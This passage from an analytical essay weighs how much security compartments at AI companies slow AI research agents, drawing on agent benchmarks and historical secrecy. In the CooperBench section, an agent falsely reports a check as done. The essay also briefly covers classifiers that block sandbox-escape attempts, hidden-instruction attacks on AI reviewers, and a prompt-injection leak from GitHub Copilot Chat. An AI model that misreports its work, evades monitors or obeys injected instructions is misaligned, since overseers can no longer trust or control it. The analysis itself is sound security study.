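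Losing the cluster also makes other restrictions more harmful. In tests by Qin and colleagues, agents without experiment history caught up because they had time to run their own experiments. An agent that also lacks the cluster can't do that. The combined loss could therefore be much larger than a company would expect from testing each restriction separately.

A company could still give each compartment its own machines in the cluster, where an agent could work freely. At ISL4, the operating system would stop the agent from attaching a debugger to another compartment's jobs. If a faulty upgrade crashed jobs everywhere, as in Anthropic's case, it could probably still find the cause from the crashes in its own compartment. It would have more trouble with a fault that appears only when two teams' systems interact.

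Separate machines cost more because one compartment can't use another's spare capacity. Suppose 16 compartments each need 100 servers on average, with a standard deviation of 30, and their needs vary independently. To cover two standard deviations above the average, each compartment needs 160 servers, or 2,560 in total. A shared cluster would need only 1,840, because busy periods in some compartments coincide with quiet ones in others. Separation would require 39% more servers, though the difference would be smaller if the compartments' needs rose and fell together.

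### Outside AI services

A research agent may use AI models from other companies to write code, check its reasoning or grade its results. Using them can reveal far more than a web search does. A coding assistant needs to read the code it works on, so if its model runs on a vendor's servers, the vendor receives whole files.

At ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore include a measure called "disallowance of nonlocal AI code assistants". Under this measure, developers working with sensitive insights do not use cloud assistants that have to communicate with third-party vendors. A company can still use a model on its own servers, since the code then stays inside the company.

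This removes most of the burden for a leading AI company. Anthropic's engineers, for example, mainly need Claude, and Anthropic has Claude's weights. The rule would be much harder on a smaller company that relies on another company's model. The smaller company would have to use an open model, which may be weaker than the best commercial ones, and buy or rent enough chips to run it.

Even a leading company would lose something, because another developer's model may be better at a particular task or may notice mistakes that the company's own models tend to share. An open model on the company's own servers could provide some of this variety. It is also unclear whether a model running in a rented data centre counts as local, because the rule concerns assistants that communicate with outside vendors, and many AI companies rent computing power from such vendors.

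Running a model locally also creates a security problem. ISL4 calls for compartments to share as few services as possible, presumably including the servers that run the agents' model. If every compartment has its own copy of the company's best model, an attacker has more places to steal the weights from. The company could give the compartments a weaker model, but its agents would be less capable on every task. That could hurt their work more than losing access to outside services would.

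### Approval prompts and sandboxes

How much time an agent loses to approvals depends on how often it stops to ask and how long it waits for an answer. It may need approval for every command or only for actions outside its working folder. A person watching the screen can answer in seconds, while a security team may take hours.

A sandbox can replace many of these prompts. It is a sealed environment where the agent's actions can't affect anything outside, so the agent can edit files, run tests and even delete its whole working folder without asking. It needs approval only to bring something in or send something out.

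The number of prompts a sandbox removes is a misleading measure of the time it saves. Suppose an agent prompts a person for approval 40 times during a task. Thirty-six of the prompts are to edit a file or run a test, and the person answers each in one minute. The other four are for material outside the agent's compartment and take 30 minutes each, so the agent waits 156 minutes in total. A sandbox would remove the 36 quick prompts, which are 90% of the prompts but only 23% of the waiting time. The remaining wait depends on how the company handles access to other compartments.

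Removing the quick prompts may still improve security, because someone who has to answer 40 requests will probably start approving them without much thought. If there are only four requests, they are likely to consider each one more carefully.

Stricter security levels would slow the remaining approvals. At ISL3, administrative access requires a specific justification and expires after a set period. That suits a short repair, but an agent working for several days might lose access before it finishes. At ISL4, no one person can open the most sensitive insights, so an agent that needs them would have to wait for two people to approve access.

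Automatic checks avoid most of this delay because an agent that behaves well doesn't have to wait for anyone. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that the company introduced while its evaluations were paused. The classifier flags attempts to probe or escape a test environment and unexpected internet access. It blocks flagged actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person.

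False alarms from such a check can interrupt legitimate work, and long tasks are the most likely to trigger one. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one action in 1,000. If a task takes 200 actions, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%. If every alarm ends the task, the company loses nearly a fifth of its agents' long tasks. With one false alarm in 10,000 actions, the loss would fall to about 2%. Pausing the agent until a person has looked at the alarm would also save most of the work, though the agent would have to wait.

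### Can a smaller set of tools help?

Taking tools away could sometimes improve an agent's work. A model chooses a tool from a list of names and descriptions, and a longer list is more likely to include several that look suitable. The descriptions also take up space in the context window.

The closest evidence comes from tests of written records by Zhu and colleagues. The right summary of earlier work helped Claude, but not when Claude had to find it among all the others. Tools may be easier to choose between because each comes with a description of its purpose, but an agent with five ways to search the company's files has a similar problem.

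Small improvements in choosing tools can add up over a task. If a task requires five choices and the agent makes each one correctly 85% of the time, it gets all five right in 44% of tasks. If a shorter list of tools raises its accuracy to 95% per choice, it gets all five right in 77% of tasks.

Now suppose the company shortened the list for secrecy, and one task in ten needs a tool that was removed. The agent can then succeed in at most 70% of tasks, since 0.9 × 0.77 ≈ 0.70. That is still much better than 44%, so a company that compared only these two set-ups might conclude that its security rules had made the agent more useful. But it could have reached 77% by removing only the tools that no task needs. The restriction therefore lowers the success rate by about seven points, but the gain from having a shorter list hides this loss.

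A company can get the benefit of a short tool list without taking away permissions if it shows the agent a few common tools at first and lets it search for others when it needs them. A security team, however, decides which tools to remove by what they could reveal, so it may remove a database query that agents use every hour and leave a dozen chart-drawing tools that they never use.

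## How much of the loss can controlled sharing win back?

An agent that can't open another team's files can still ask that team for help. The team might send a summary, let the agent run a program without seeing its code, or give it access to the files for a single task. These methods work well when the agent knows what to ask for, but much less well for debugging. Most of them also make the agent wait.

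### A request from one team to another

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate their security levels with an invented company. Its training team has a secret recipe, a set of techniques and settings that lets it train models with far less compute than its competitors need. Dr. Chen, a researcher on the data team, must help decide which data to prioritise next, so she needs to know how the recipe's savings depend on the mix of training data.

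Without any security, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read. At ISL1, Dr. Chen reads it in the training team's repository. From ISL2 upwards, she gets only a summary. The table replaces Dr. Chen with an agent. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote the example about people, so the last column is a judgement about how the rules would affect an agent.

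| Level | Who must act | What the agent receives | What it can no longer work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL2 | The data team's manager and the training team's lead | A summary of how the savings vary with the data | Why the savings vary |
| ISL3 | The owner of the training compartment, and a researcher inside it who writes the summary | A summary without techniques or settings, sent through a logged channel | Whether the finding holds for data that the summary leaves out, unless it makes another formal request |
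| ISL4 | Two authorised members of the training compartment, and the staff who run a secure transfer system | The same summary with a hidden marker that identifies the recipient | How the finding fits with results elsewhere, because its notes carry the same limits as the summary |
| ISL5 | Administrators, two researchers who write the summary, a security officer, and two people for the handover | The same summary on removable media | Whom to ask, or whether it has misunderstood, without repeating the whole process |

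The summary contains much the same information at all four levels, so most of the extra loss above ISL2 comes from delay. ISL2's other advantage is that the team lead can still share the full recipe if the summary isn't enough.

Suppose that, according to the summary, the recipe saves 40% of compute when a tenth of the data is code, but only 25% when a third of it is. An agent with only the summary would sensibly recommend using less code. If it also had the recipe, it could run its own tests and might find that the savings fall only because much of the code is duplicated. It would then recommend removing the duplicates and keeping the rest. Both recommendations fit the summary, so without the recipe the agent would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

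Follow-up questions would help, but at ISL3 and above, the monitoring system can mistake them for an attack. It raises an alert the first time material passes between these two compartments, and it treats a pattern of requests to several compartments as a possible sign of theft. A person might ask three questions in a week, while an agent could easily ask 30 in a morning, so the company would have to limit the agent's questions or accept many more false alarms.

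ISL4 adds two problems that probably affect agents more than people. An agent writes notes, scripts and logs all the time, so the limits that carry over from the summary could soon cover most of its work. The company may also plant slightly altered versions of recipes or settings to trace a leak to whoever received that version. An agent that relies on an altered setting in an experiment may reach a wrong conclusion.

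At ISL5, the administrators who pass on the request are cleared to see who is asking whom but not the technical content, so they can't help the agent improve a badly worded question. If the question is vague, the agent will probably wait several days and get a vague answer.

### Checked summaries

A summary works best when the agent can state its question in advance and the answer is short. Dr. Chen's request is a good example, and so is asking whether anyone has already tried an idea on a large model. A one-line answer to that question could save weeks of repeated work without revealing much.

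Short summaries are a poor substitute for code, as Sam-Bodden's tests showed. The writer has to guess what the reader will need, and someone whose job is to protect a secret will tend to leave out anything that might reveal it. A table of results for many data mixes would often be more useful than a paragraph, and it need not reveal how the recipe works.

### Running a program without reading it

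The training team could instead provide a callable interface, a service that the agent can use without seeing the code behind it. The agent would submit a data mix, and the service would train a small model on it with the secret recipe and return the final loss. The agent could test mixes that nobody on the training team had thought of, without waiting for anyone to write a summary.

*MirrorCode*, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, gives a good idea of how much agents can learn this way. Agents must rebuild a complete program that they can run but not read, and their version must produce exactly the same output as the original. They get the program's documentation and some example tests, but no internet access. Epoch AI hides an average of 34% of the tests until the final scoring to prevent agents from memorising answers.

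Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, reports that agents rebuilt 17 of the benchmark's 25 target programs perfectly at least once and reached more than 99% on another four. One of the larger successes was pkl, a configuration language with 61,000 lines of code. Agents had the most trouble with a tool that checks and formats Python code, a mathematics package and an email authentication library.

Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology program of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only on a rarely used command for editing dates. Harder programs can take much longer, and one run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

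Opus 4.7 led the benchmark at its release with 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Newer models are better at this kind of work. The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to August 13, 2026* (2026) reports that in a similar benchmark, ProgramBench, Claude Opus 5 fully rebuilt nine programs, including the database SQLite and the video tool FFmpeg. That was more than four times as many as the previous best model.

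These results suggest that hiding code does little harm when an agent only needs to use the code and can run it freely. But several features of MirrorCode make the task easier than research at an AI company:

- The programs are public, so models may have seen the code in training. Epoch AI doubts that this explains most of the success, because agents rebuilt some programs that they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on others that they apparently had.
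- The programs give exact, repeatable output. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 453*, points out that such output can itself serve as a specification. The loss from a training run varies by chance, so an agent might need several runs to detect a small effect.
- Running a program costs almost nothing. If each call to the training team's service took 20 minutes, checking 2,001 cases one after another would take about 28 days.

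MirrorCode also doesn't test debugging. The original program is correct by definition, so the agent has to copy any bugs in it. An agent investigating a loss spike, however, has to decide whether the hidden program is wrong and why.

An interface that reveals enough to be useful may also reveal the secret. An agent that can rebuild a program from its behaviour could also rebuild another team's optimiser, and so could an attacker who controls the agent. The copy may have a very different design. In *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), models tended to put everything in one file and wrote code quite unlike the human versions. That protects the original design, but it helps little if the company wanted to hide what the optimiser does. The company can limit the number of calls or round the results, but both make the service less useful to its own agents.

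### Search that respects permissions

Search helps when an agent has permission to read a document but doesn't know it exists. The system has to check permissions before any text reaches the model. Federal News Network's *Securing AI in federal and defense missions* (2026) describes the danger of a single index for documents at several classification levels. If the search step ignores those levels, the model can include classified material in an answer to someone without clearance. Checking only the final answer is much less safe, because the model may have reworded the classified material.

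This kind of search recovers almost none of the loss from files that the agent isn't allowed to read. But it keeps the company from losing more than it intended, since the alternative may be to switch off search altogether. OpenAI's data agent already works this way, using each employee's own permissions.

Hidden results can also mislead an agent. If it searches for earlier work on an idea and finds nothing, it can't tell whether nobody has tried the idea or the result is hidden in another compartment. The system could reply that a matching record exists and name a contact, so that the agent could ask for it. However, that reply reveals that the other team has worked on the idea, and an attacker could send thousands of queries to learn roughly what each compartment contains.

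At ISL4 and ISL5, search would mostly work only inside each compartment, so the agent would have to know whom to ask.

### Temporary access for one task

A company can also give an agent access to both compartments for a single task. It could start a fresh copy of the agent in a sealed environment, let it read both sets of files, check its output, and then delete the copy and all its notes. The company would also have to keep the records of that session out of future models' training data.

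This could recover nearly all of the loss for that task, since the agent would have full access while it worked. It suits jobs with a small result, such as fixing a crash or deciding which of two components is at fault. It doesn't suit long projects, because the agent would need both sets of files for weeks and the compartments would do little to keep them separate.

The result can still reveal the secret. A fix to the data team's code may make sense only to someone who knows the recipe, or may let a reader work out the recipe. The temporary agent is also a very attractive target, because an attacker who takes it over can read two compartments at once.

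ISL5 would probably rule this out for the most sensitive compartments. It bars staff from having access to two at once and may require a cooling-off period when they transfer. A company might reasonably relax the cooling-off rule for agents, because a deleted copy retains no information. It would have more reason to keep the rule against simultaneous access, which also limits how much an attacker can steal in one attack.

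### Debugging across a boundary

Suppose the data team's agent adds a collection of long technical documents to the training data. The loss spikes in the next run with the secret recipe, but the same data causes no trouble with a public recipe. The spike happens because the secret recipe groups documents of similar length, so the longest ones all arrive together. The agent doesn't know about the grouping, and the training team doesn't know that long documents were added.

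A summary of the training recipe is unlikely to help. The training team might describe how the recipe handles code, web text and books, because those seem relevant to data, but it has no reason to mention document length until somebody suspects that it matters.

If the recipe has 40 details, each equally likely to be responsible, and each summary covers five new ones, the agent will need an average of 4.5 summaries to reach the responsible detail. At six hours per summary, that takes 27 hours. By then the agent will have learned an average of 22 or 23 details, so even a successful diagnosis would typically reveal more than half of the recipe. A careful reviewer would probably stop the process before then.

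An interface works better here because the data team's agent can submit half of the new documents, check whether the loss still spikes, and keep dividing them until it finds that long documents are responsible. It can then send one precise message to the training team, whose agent should quickly think of the grouping. The data team's agent learns very little about the recipe.

That approach fails if the spike appears only in very large runs, which are too expensive to repeat for a test. It also fails if the agent finds the documents, deletes them and looks no further, because the run would recover but the model would lose useful data. Temporary access would be better in these cases, if the company allows it.

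### Two agents that each see half

A company could also keep an agent in each compartment and let the two exchange messages. Experiments with older models suggest that this loses a lot even when the agents can tell each other anything.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents 652 programming tasks. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same project, working in its own copy of the code. The features were compatible but usually affected the same parts of the program. The test then merged their changes and checked both features. Agents using GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that added both features.

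Messages between agents made no significant difference to success, but they did reduce clashing edits, particularly when an agent began by announcing its plan. Clashes occurred in 29.4% of runs that began with a plan and 51.5% of the others. Agents often agreed on which lines each would edit without agreeing on what the code should do. In one case, they divided the lines successfully but never discussed the values that their two features had to share.

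Khatua and colleagues also read 50 failed runs. In 42% of them, the main cause was that one agent had explained its work and the other carried on as if it didn't exist. In another 32%, an agent failed to do what it had promised. One agent, for example, promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had done so, but the check was missing from the merged code. Its partner couldn't see that agent's copy of the code and had to trust the report.

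Agents in separate compartments would have the same difficulty checking each other's claims. A company could reduce it by having a neutral system combine their work, run the tests and return the results to both sides. The agents could also exchange the exact names and inputs of their functions, which give a partner something definite to build on and usually reveal less than the code.

Both agents in *CooperBench* started with the same complete repository, so the experiment hid only each agent's work in progress from the other. Agents in compartments would see less and probably do worse. But Khatua and colleagues chose tasks that were likely to conflict, and current models are much stronger than the ones they tested.

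*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing divided information. It splits the data for 30 kinds of puzzle among groups of 2 to 100 agents, which can send each other anything. Every agent must give the complete answer. The table compares pairs of agents with a single agent that has all the data, all running the open model GPT-OSS-120B.

| Type of puzzle | One agent with all the data | Two agents with half each | Share of success lost |
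|---|---|---|---|
| Combining simple results, such as finding the largest number | 96.7% | 82.0% | 15% |
| Passing results along a chain, such as running totals | 90.0% | 62.0% | 31% |
| Reorganising all the data, such as sorting | 80.0% | 41.0% | 49% |

The loss was larger when the answer depended more on how the two halves fitted together. Dr. Chen's question is like the first type of puzzle, because one side can work out its part and report a short result. Debugging a fault that involves both compartments is more like the last type.

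Many agents answered before they had heard from enough of the others. In one puzzle, an agent submitted a wrong answer after contacting only 28 of the 100 agents. Other agents received all the data but combined it incorrectly. An agent in a compartment could more easily make the mistake of answering too early, because it may not know how many other teams have relevant information.

These percentages are a poor forecast for an AI company. Liu and colleagues tested three open models well behind today's best, and a company would need only one agent, not all of them, to reach the right answer. But the agents in these puzzles could have solved them by sending each other all their data, which a compartment would forbid.

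### What waiting costs

Waiting for an answer slows an agent down, even if the answer is perfect. An agent that works for two hours, asks a question and waits six hours for the answer is active only 25% of the time. The table shows how long an agent would need to finish a chain of experiments that involves 20 hours of work with full access, where each experiment depends on the one before. These are worked examples, not measurements.

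| Situation | Work before each request | Wait | Time active | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | – | None | 100% | 20 hours |
| Ten requests | 2 hours | 6 hours | 25% | 80 hours |
| Half as many requests | 4 hours | 6 hours | 40% | 50 hours |
| Ten requests, agent twice as fast | 1 hour | 6 hours | 14% | 70 hours |
| Ten requests, quick answers | 2 hours | 30 minutes | 80% | 25 hours |

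The company can restore the agent's weekly output by giving it four unrelated tasks, so that it works on one while the other three wait for answers. But each chain of experiments still takes 80 hours instead of 20. This delay hardly matters if the company has hundreds of independent ideas to test, but extra tasks don't help if it has one failing training run to fix.

A faster agent doesn't help much either. Doubling its speed shortens the chain from 80 hours to 70, whereas with full access it would halve the time. As models improve, a fixed wait will therefore cancel a growing share of their potential speedup. Shortening the wait or avoiding requests, for example by having the agent ask several questions at once, will become more worthwhile.

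Running tasks in parallel also creates more work for reviewers. An agent that keeps four tasks going sends 12 requests a day. If each takes 20 minutes to check, one agent needs four hours of human work a day, and 1,000 agents would need 500 full-time reviewers. With fewer reviewers, requests would pile up and the six-hour wait would grow. Parallel tasks therefore restore output only if the company has enough reviewers, or if most requests don't need human review.

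### Could AI reviewers shorten the wait?

An AI reviewer could read a request and check a summary in minutes. If the wait fell from six hours to six minutes, the agent would be active 95% of the time, and the chain of ten requests would take 21 hours instead of 80. To make a good decision, the reviewer would need to see quite a lot:

- The request and the task behind it, so that it can judge whether the agent needs the answer.
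- The original material. Without it, the reviewer can't tell whether a summary is accurate, or whether a harmless-looking number is one of the recipe's settings.
- Clear guidance on which facts the company wants to protect.
- Everything that the compartment has already released to the same team. If the recipe has 40 details and each answer reveals two, no single answer looks serious, but 20 answers give away the whole recipe.

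A reviewer that checks requests for the whole company would therefore have access to every compartment, which is what compartments exist to prevent. It would also read text written by the agents it checks. An attacker who controls one of those agents could hide instructions in a request, as researchers did to make GitHub Copilot Chat leak private code.

A safer design is to keep a separate reviewer inside each compartment, with access only to that compartment's files and record of releases. An attacker who fooled one reviewer could obtain at most that compartment's secrets. But nobody would see the combined releases from several compartments, so one team could collect a little from each and piece together something important.

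Two copies of the same model would be a weak replacement for the two people who must approve a request at ISL4. If two reviewers each miss 5% of dangerous releases and their mistakes are independent, only 0.25% get past both. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the share that gets past both could be close to 5%. Pairing an AI reviewer with a person, or with a model from a different developer that runs on the company's own servers, should make the checks more independent.

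The company could also let AI reviewers approve only routine requests, such as a single number in a fixed format. If they handled nine requests in ten within six minutes and people answered the rest in six hours, the average wait would be about 41 minutes, and the chain of experiments would take about 27 hours. Debugging would benefit less than this average suggests, because it often requires details that nobody has asked for before, and an AI reviewer would pass those requests to a person most often.

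## What has secrecy cost human research organisations?

Governments and companies hid parts of their research from their own staff long before anyone used AI agents. Their experience is only indirect evidence about agents, but it covers years of real research, which no benchmark does. In the most famous case, the American Manhattan Project to build the first atomic bombs, some scientists thought that secrecy slowed the work, though the best-documented delays mostly had other causes. Studies of secret patents and research mice give clearer evidence that restricting access reduces later research.

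### Groves's compartments

General Leslie Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project in September 1942. His memoir, quoted in Isegoria's *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood* (2025), describes his rule that each member should understand his own part in the work, "that, and nothing more". Many workers didn't know they were making a bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum, workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, and nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission.

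Groves believed that intelligence services learn a great deal by combining small facts, and he makes this point about published information in Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source* (2025). A worker who knows only part of a project can't reveal the rest. Groves also wanted people to concentrate on their own jobs, which the Nuclear Museum sums up as "Stick to your knitting!"

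The senior scientists at Los Alamos, the isolated laboratory that designed the bomb, had more freedom to share information, but only inside the laboratory. Their director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, insisted on weekly talks about their results because he thought they needed these exchanges to solve difficult problems. Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data* describes a June 1943 memo in which Oppenheimer sought a compromise between the full exchange most scientists wanted and Groves's strict rule.

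An AI company could copy this arrangement by putting all the agents on a project in one well-guarded compartment instead of dividing the project between several. But a single spy inside that compartment can steal a great deal of information, as Klaus Fuchs did at Los Alamos for the Soviet Union.

Nobody can say how much the weekly talks helped, because no similar laboratory tried to design a bomb without them. The scientists' work may not have set the project's pace. *Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg, 1995) describes their work as one of many critical components. If the factories were the bottleneck, a month lost in the laboratory might not have delayed the bomb. Similarly, lost research time might not delay an AI company whose researchers are waiting for chips.

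### What delayed the early uranium work?

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who helped start the American work on uranium, complained about delays at the time and later. The table draws on his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, a letter in which Szilard (1944) objected to the project's priorities, and an account of the British reports in the online encyclopedia Knowledge (XXG).

| Period | What happened | Apparent cause |
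|---|---|---|
| June 1939 to spring 1940 | Nobody in the United States ran an experiment on a chain reaction in natural uranium | The scientists were waiting for government money |
| From June 1940 | The government dissolved a group of scientific advisers, and Szilard says the work then stopped for six months | Officials feared criticism for relying on recent immigrants |
| 1941 | Lyman Briggs, who chaired the government's uranium committee, locked British reports on the bomb in a safe | Probably secrecy |
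| November 1943 to March 1944 | Nobody tested whether a possible reactor coolant was safe to use with beryllium | The laboratory had orders to concentrate on another design |

The only clear case of hidden information delaying the work is the British report that Briggs locked in his safe. Mark Oliphant, a physicist working in Britain, had to explain the urgency to American scientists in person. The Nuclear Museum says that the leaders of American war research moved quickly once they had the report, so they might have acted sooner if Briggs had passed it on.

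Szilard's six-month standstill is less certain. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth's official account of the project, reports that a shortage of materials delayed the main experiment planned in June 1940, while other measurements went ahead. The standstill also came more than two years before Groves took over, so it cannot show what harm his compartments did.

Neither Szilard nor Groves was a neutral witness. In an interview published by the Nuclear Museum, Groves recalled being warned that Szilard wanted scientists to run the project and would resent him. Szilard supported some secrecy, and in 1939 he had urged physicists in America, Britain and France not to publish results that could help Germany. He objected mainly to rules that kept the project's own scientists from doing useful work.

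Influential people sometimes overturned bad restrictions before these did much harm. In 1940 Briggs said that Szilard and Enrico Fermi, the physicist leading the experiments, should not attend a meeting about their own research because the subject was secret. Alexander Sachs, an adviser with access to President Roosevelt, objected angrily, and Szilard and Fermi attended. In 1942 the Navy refused Arthur Compton, who was leading the work at Chicago, a security clearance because of petitions he had signed. Wellerstein describes how Vannevar Bush, the head of wartime research, overruled the Navy.

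### Help that nobody asked for

Szilard's reminiscences also describe three occasions when he benefited from people outside his group. In one, in 1939, he and Fermi had concluded that a mixture of uranium and water could sustain a chain reaction. George Placzek, a physicist from Cornell, visited and told them they were wrong. He explained that they would have to use less water because water absorbed neutrons, but the uranium would then absorb more of them. Szilard gave up on water and started thinking about graphite.

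Early in 1940, Szilard read a French paper on a similar experiment. It showed, as his own results had not, that the water mixture had come very close to working. He inferred that graphite would probably succeed. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton wrote to point out that the reaction would produce a new element, plutonium, which might also undergo fission. Szilard says that neither he nor Fermi had thought of this.

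A need-to-know rule would probably have prevented at least Placzek's correction, because nobody knew the group needed him. Szilard and Fermi had no reason to ask for the information, since they thought their conclusion was right. An agent faces the same problem when a summary from another team leaves out a detail that nobody suspects is important. These three remembered cases show how a compartment can cause a serious loss without anyone noticing, but they can't show how often outsiders help.

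### Secret patents

During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 inventions secret. Each order suspended the patent application, and an inventor who disclosed the invention could go to prison. The government lifted nearly all the orders at once in November 1945, so an invention submitted in 1940 might have stayed secret for years and one submitted in 1945 for only a few months.

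Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this difference to measure how secrecy affected later inventions. He measured the gap in citations between secret and open patents of the same type and year, then tested whether the gap was different for patents that had been secret for longer. A direct comparison of secret and open patents would not have isolated the effect of secrecy, because officials had chosen the more important inventions to keep secret, and later patents cited these over 1.5 times as often.

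Among inventors without government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited than those filed in 1940. Gross also estimated that the later patents received about 1.65 times as many citations. He found no such pattern among patents that officials considered making secret but did not, which suggests that secrecy was the cause.

Most of the missing citations would have come from patents filed three or four years after the secret ones. The difference later faded, so secrecy seems to have delayed or prevented one generation of follow-on work without making people forget the inventions permanently. It had the most effect on whether a patent received a first or second citation, and no detectable effect on its chance of receiving many. Other inventors may have followed up the most important ideas anyway.

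Gross found no detectable effect of secrecy among the government's research contractors. They are probably the closest match to teams at an AI company, because they worked for the same customer and could ask permission to share an invention with trusted suppliers. This is some evidence that controlled sharing can prevent much of the loss. But contractors also had a buyer for their secret work, which may explain why they did better. The study could also have missed a small effect.

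Besides hiding knowledge, secrecy orders withheld patent rights and could prevent inventors from selling their products. In the 1944 and 1946 catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont, Gross found about 10% of the new chemical terms from ordinary patents but almost none of those from secret patents. Firms that received many secrecy orders, especially small ones without government contracts, were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and this effect lasted until at least 1960.

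The patent results probably overstate how much compartments would harm an AI company, because it can use a secret invention in its own products and would avoid most of these commercial losses. The results also measure only later patents, and patent examiners looking for similar inventions added most of the citations. A lower count means less related work followed, but it doesn't show how much longer a given project took.

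The orders seem to have kept the inventions secret. New technical terms from the titles of secret patents did not become noticeably more common in other patents and books until 1945, when the government lifted the orders.

### Easier access to research mice

A study measured what happened when restrictions on genetically engineered mice ended. DuPont controlled the patents on two methods of making the mice, Cre-lox and Onco. Academic researchers who wanted to use them had to buy expensive licences and report their progress to the company every year. The American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016) explains that agreements with the US National Institutes of Health in 1998 and 1999 replaced these terms with a one-page form and a small fee.

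*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) linked 2,171 types of mice to the papers that first described them, then counted the later papers that cited them. It compared the Cre-lox and Onco mice with mice made by other methods, for which access had not changed. This comparison controls for trends that affected all mouse research, such as growth in funding.

Research using the newly accessible mice increased significantly, and most of the new citations came from researchers who had not used those mice before. Their papers also covered more new topics, which Murray and colleagues measured partly by counting keywords that had never appeared in earlier work on the same mouse. Meanwhile, the rate of new topics continued to fall for mice made by the most common method. The old restrictions had apparently reduced both the amount of research and the range of topics it covered.

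The study measures the effect of making access expensive and slow, not the effect of secrecy, since anyone could read the papers about the mice. Requiring approval to use another team's files has much the same effect. The cost of getting approval discourages speculative ideas most. Suppose a successful idea is worth $10,000 and a request for access takes $300 of staff time. An idea with a 10% chance of success has an expected value of $1,000, so it is worth a request. An idea with a 2% chance is worth only $200, so nobody will make the request. But 100 such ideas would produce two successes on average, worth $20,000 in total.

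Both studies cover many organisations over several years. Teams within an AI company share an employer and can meet the same afternoon, so the studies' percentages shouldn't be applied directly to them. The direction of the effect is more likely to hold there too, particularly for work that depends on someone trying an unexpected idea.

### OpenAI's tents and METR's codenames

In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was using "information tenting", in which employees can learn about a project only after the company has given them access. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, people working on the o1 model, codenamed Strawberry, could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access.

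SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) says that the policy made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development. One person told the Financial Times that "you either had everything or nothing", but that OpenAI later began giving more people access to only the things they needed. This suggests that the first tents were too large, and that the company could reduce these problems while keeping its work compartmentalised.

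These reports rely on what a few unnamed people said, and they include no figure for the delay. OpenAI finished o1 despite the restrictions, but it might have finished sooner without them. The complaint about "everything or nothing" is still informative because it describes a particular design fault. If a project has ten secrets and a colleague needs one, a company that keeps them all in a single tent must either reveal all ten or withhold the one the colleague needs.

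METR, which tests AI models for their developers, uses much narrower compartments. Its February 2026 policy has six levels of confidentiality. When a developer provides access to an unreleased model, METR gives the model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers evaluating it can run it and read its answers. They work in a secret copy of METR's agent and analysis code, which people outside the evaluation can't open.

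Most of METR's methods, test tasks and software remain available to its wider staff, and METR eventually publishes much of this work. A researcher outside the evaluation therefore loses access to the results for one model, but can still improve the shared tools. The separate copies probably create some extra work, because somebody has to transfer general improvements from a secret copy to the shared version without revealing the model. METR doesn't estimate how much work this adds.

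This arrangement suits METR because its most sensitive information is about other companies' models, and its shared tools don't depend on that information. An AI company would find the arrangement harder to copy because its most valuable secret may be in code that every team uses. It could still limit individual experiments and new ideas to small groups until it adopts them widely.

### People and agents in compartments

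Compartments should harm research by AI agents less than research by humans, in several ways. Fermi could not be both inside and outside a secret project, so excluding him meant losing his skill. But a company can run the same model in every compartment, so every team has the best available researcher, even though each copy lacks some information.

Admitting an agent to confidential work is also faster than admitting a person. METR trains new employees individually and asks them mock questions to test whether they can keep a secret. An agent can read its instructions and a project's files within minutes, and the company can give it access to one file for one task. Such narrow permissions would avoid the "everything or nothing" problem, as long as staff don't have to approve each one by hand.

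Agents are also unlikely to reveal secrets the way people do when they talk over lunch. METR warns its staff about calendar entries on meeting-room screens, thin walls and bets on prediction markets. The company can record every message an agent sends, although web searches may still leak secrets. Firms that received many secrecy orders apparently moved to other fields because secrecy had made their work less profitable, which agents won't do.

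Compartments could also hinder agents more than human researchers in other ways. An agent gets no visitors like Placzek unless the company arranges them. Its colleagues are often copies of the same model, which would probably accept the same wrong argument. The company could copy Oppenheimer's weekly talks by having agents on the same project post their results for others, preferably including people and different models, to criticise. Criticism from outside the compartment would be harder to arrange, though someone outside may have the missing knowledge.

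An agent may not know whom to ask. Employees remember former colleagues and usually know roughly what other teams do, even when they can't see the details, but an agent starting a new task has only the records it can search. A directory of projects and contacts would help, but even that could reveal secrets. METR tells its staff that merely confirming they don't have access to something can give information away.

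People can also misjudge who knows a secret. In 1939 the physicist Isidor Rabi discovered that a colleague in Illinois knew about Szilard's results and concluded that they were no longer secret, but Szilard had told the colleague in confidence. According to Szilard, this mistake helped persuade Columbia University to publish. AI agents could avoid such mistakes by checking the access list, if the company lets them see it.

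An excluded agent also has nobody like Sachs to complain on its behalf, and it may guess instead of reporting that a file is missing. The company could look for such cases by regularly giving a few agents wider access and comparing their results with those of restricted agents.

Secrecy in human organisations has usually been less strict than the written rules suggest. Scientists wrote to friends, contractors obtained exceptions, and people took general know-how with them when they changed jobs. The historical record therefore mostly shows the cost of partial secrecy. A company that enforces access limits in software and deletes each agent's memory after a task would close many of these informal routes. The same written rules would then protect its information better, but its agents could lose more than people did.

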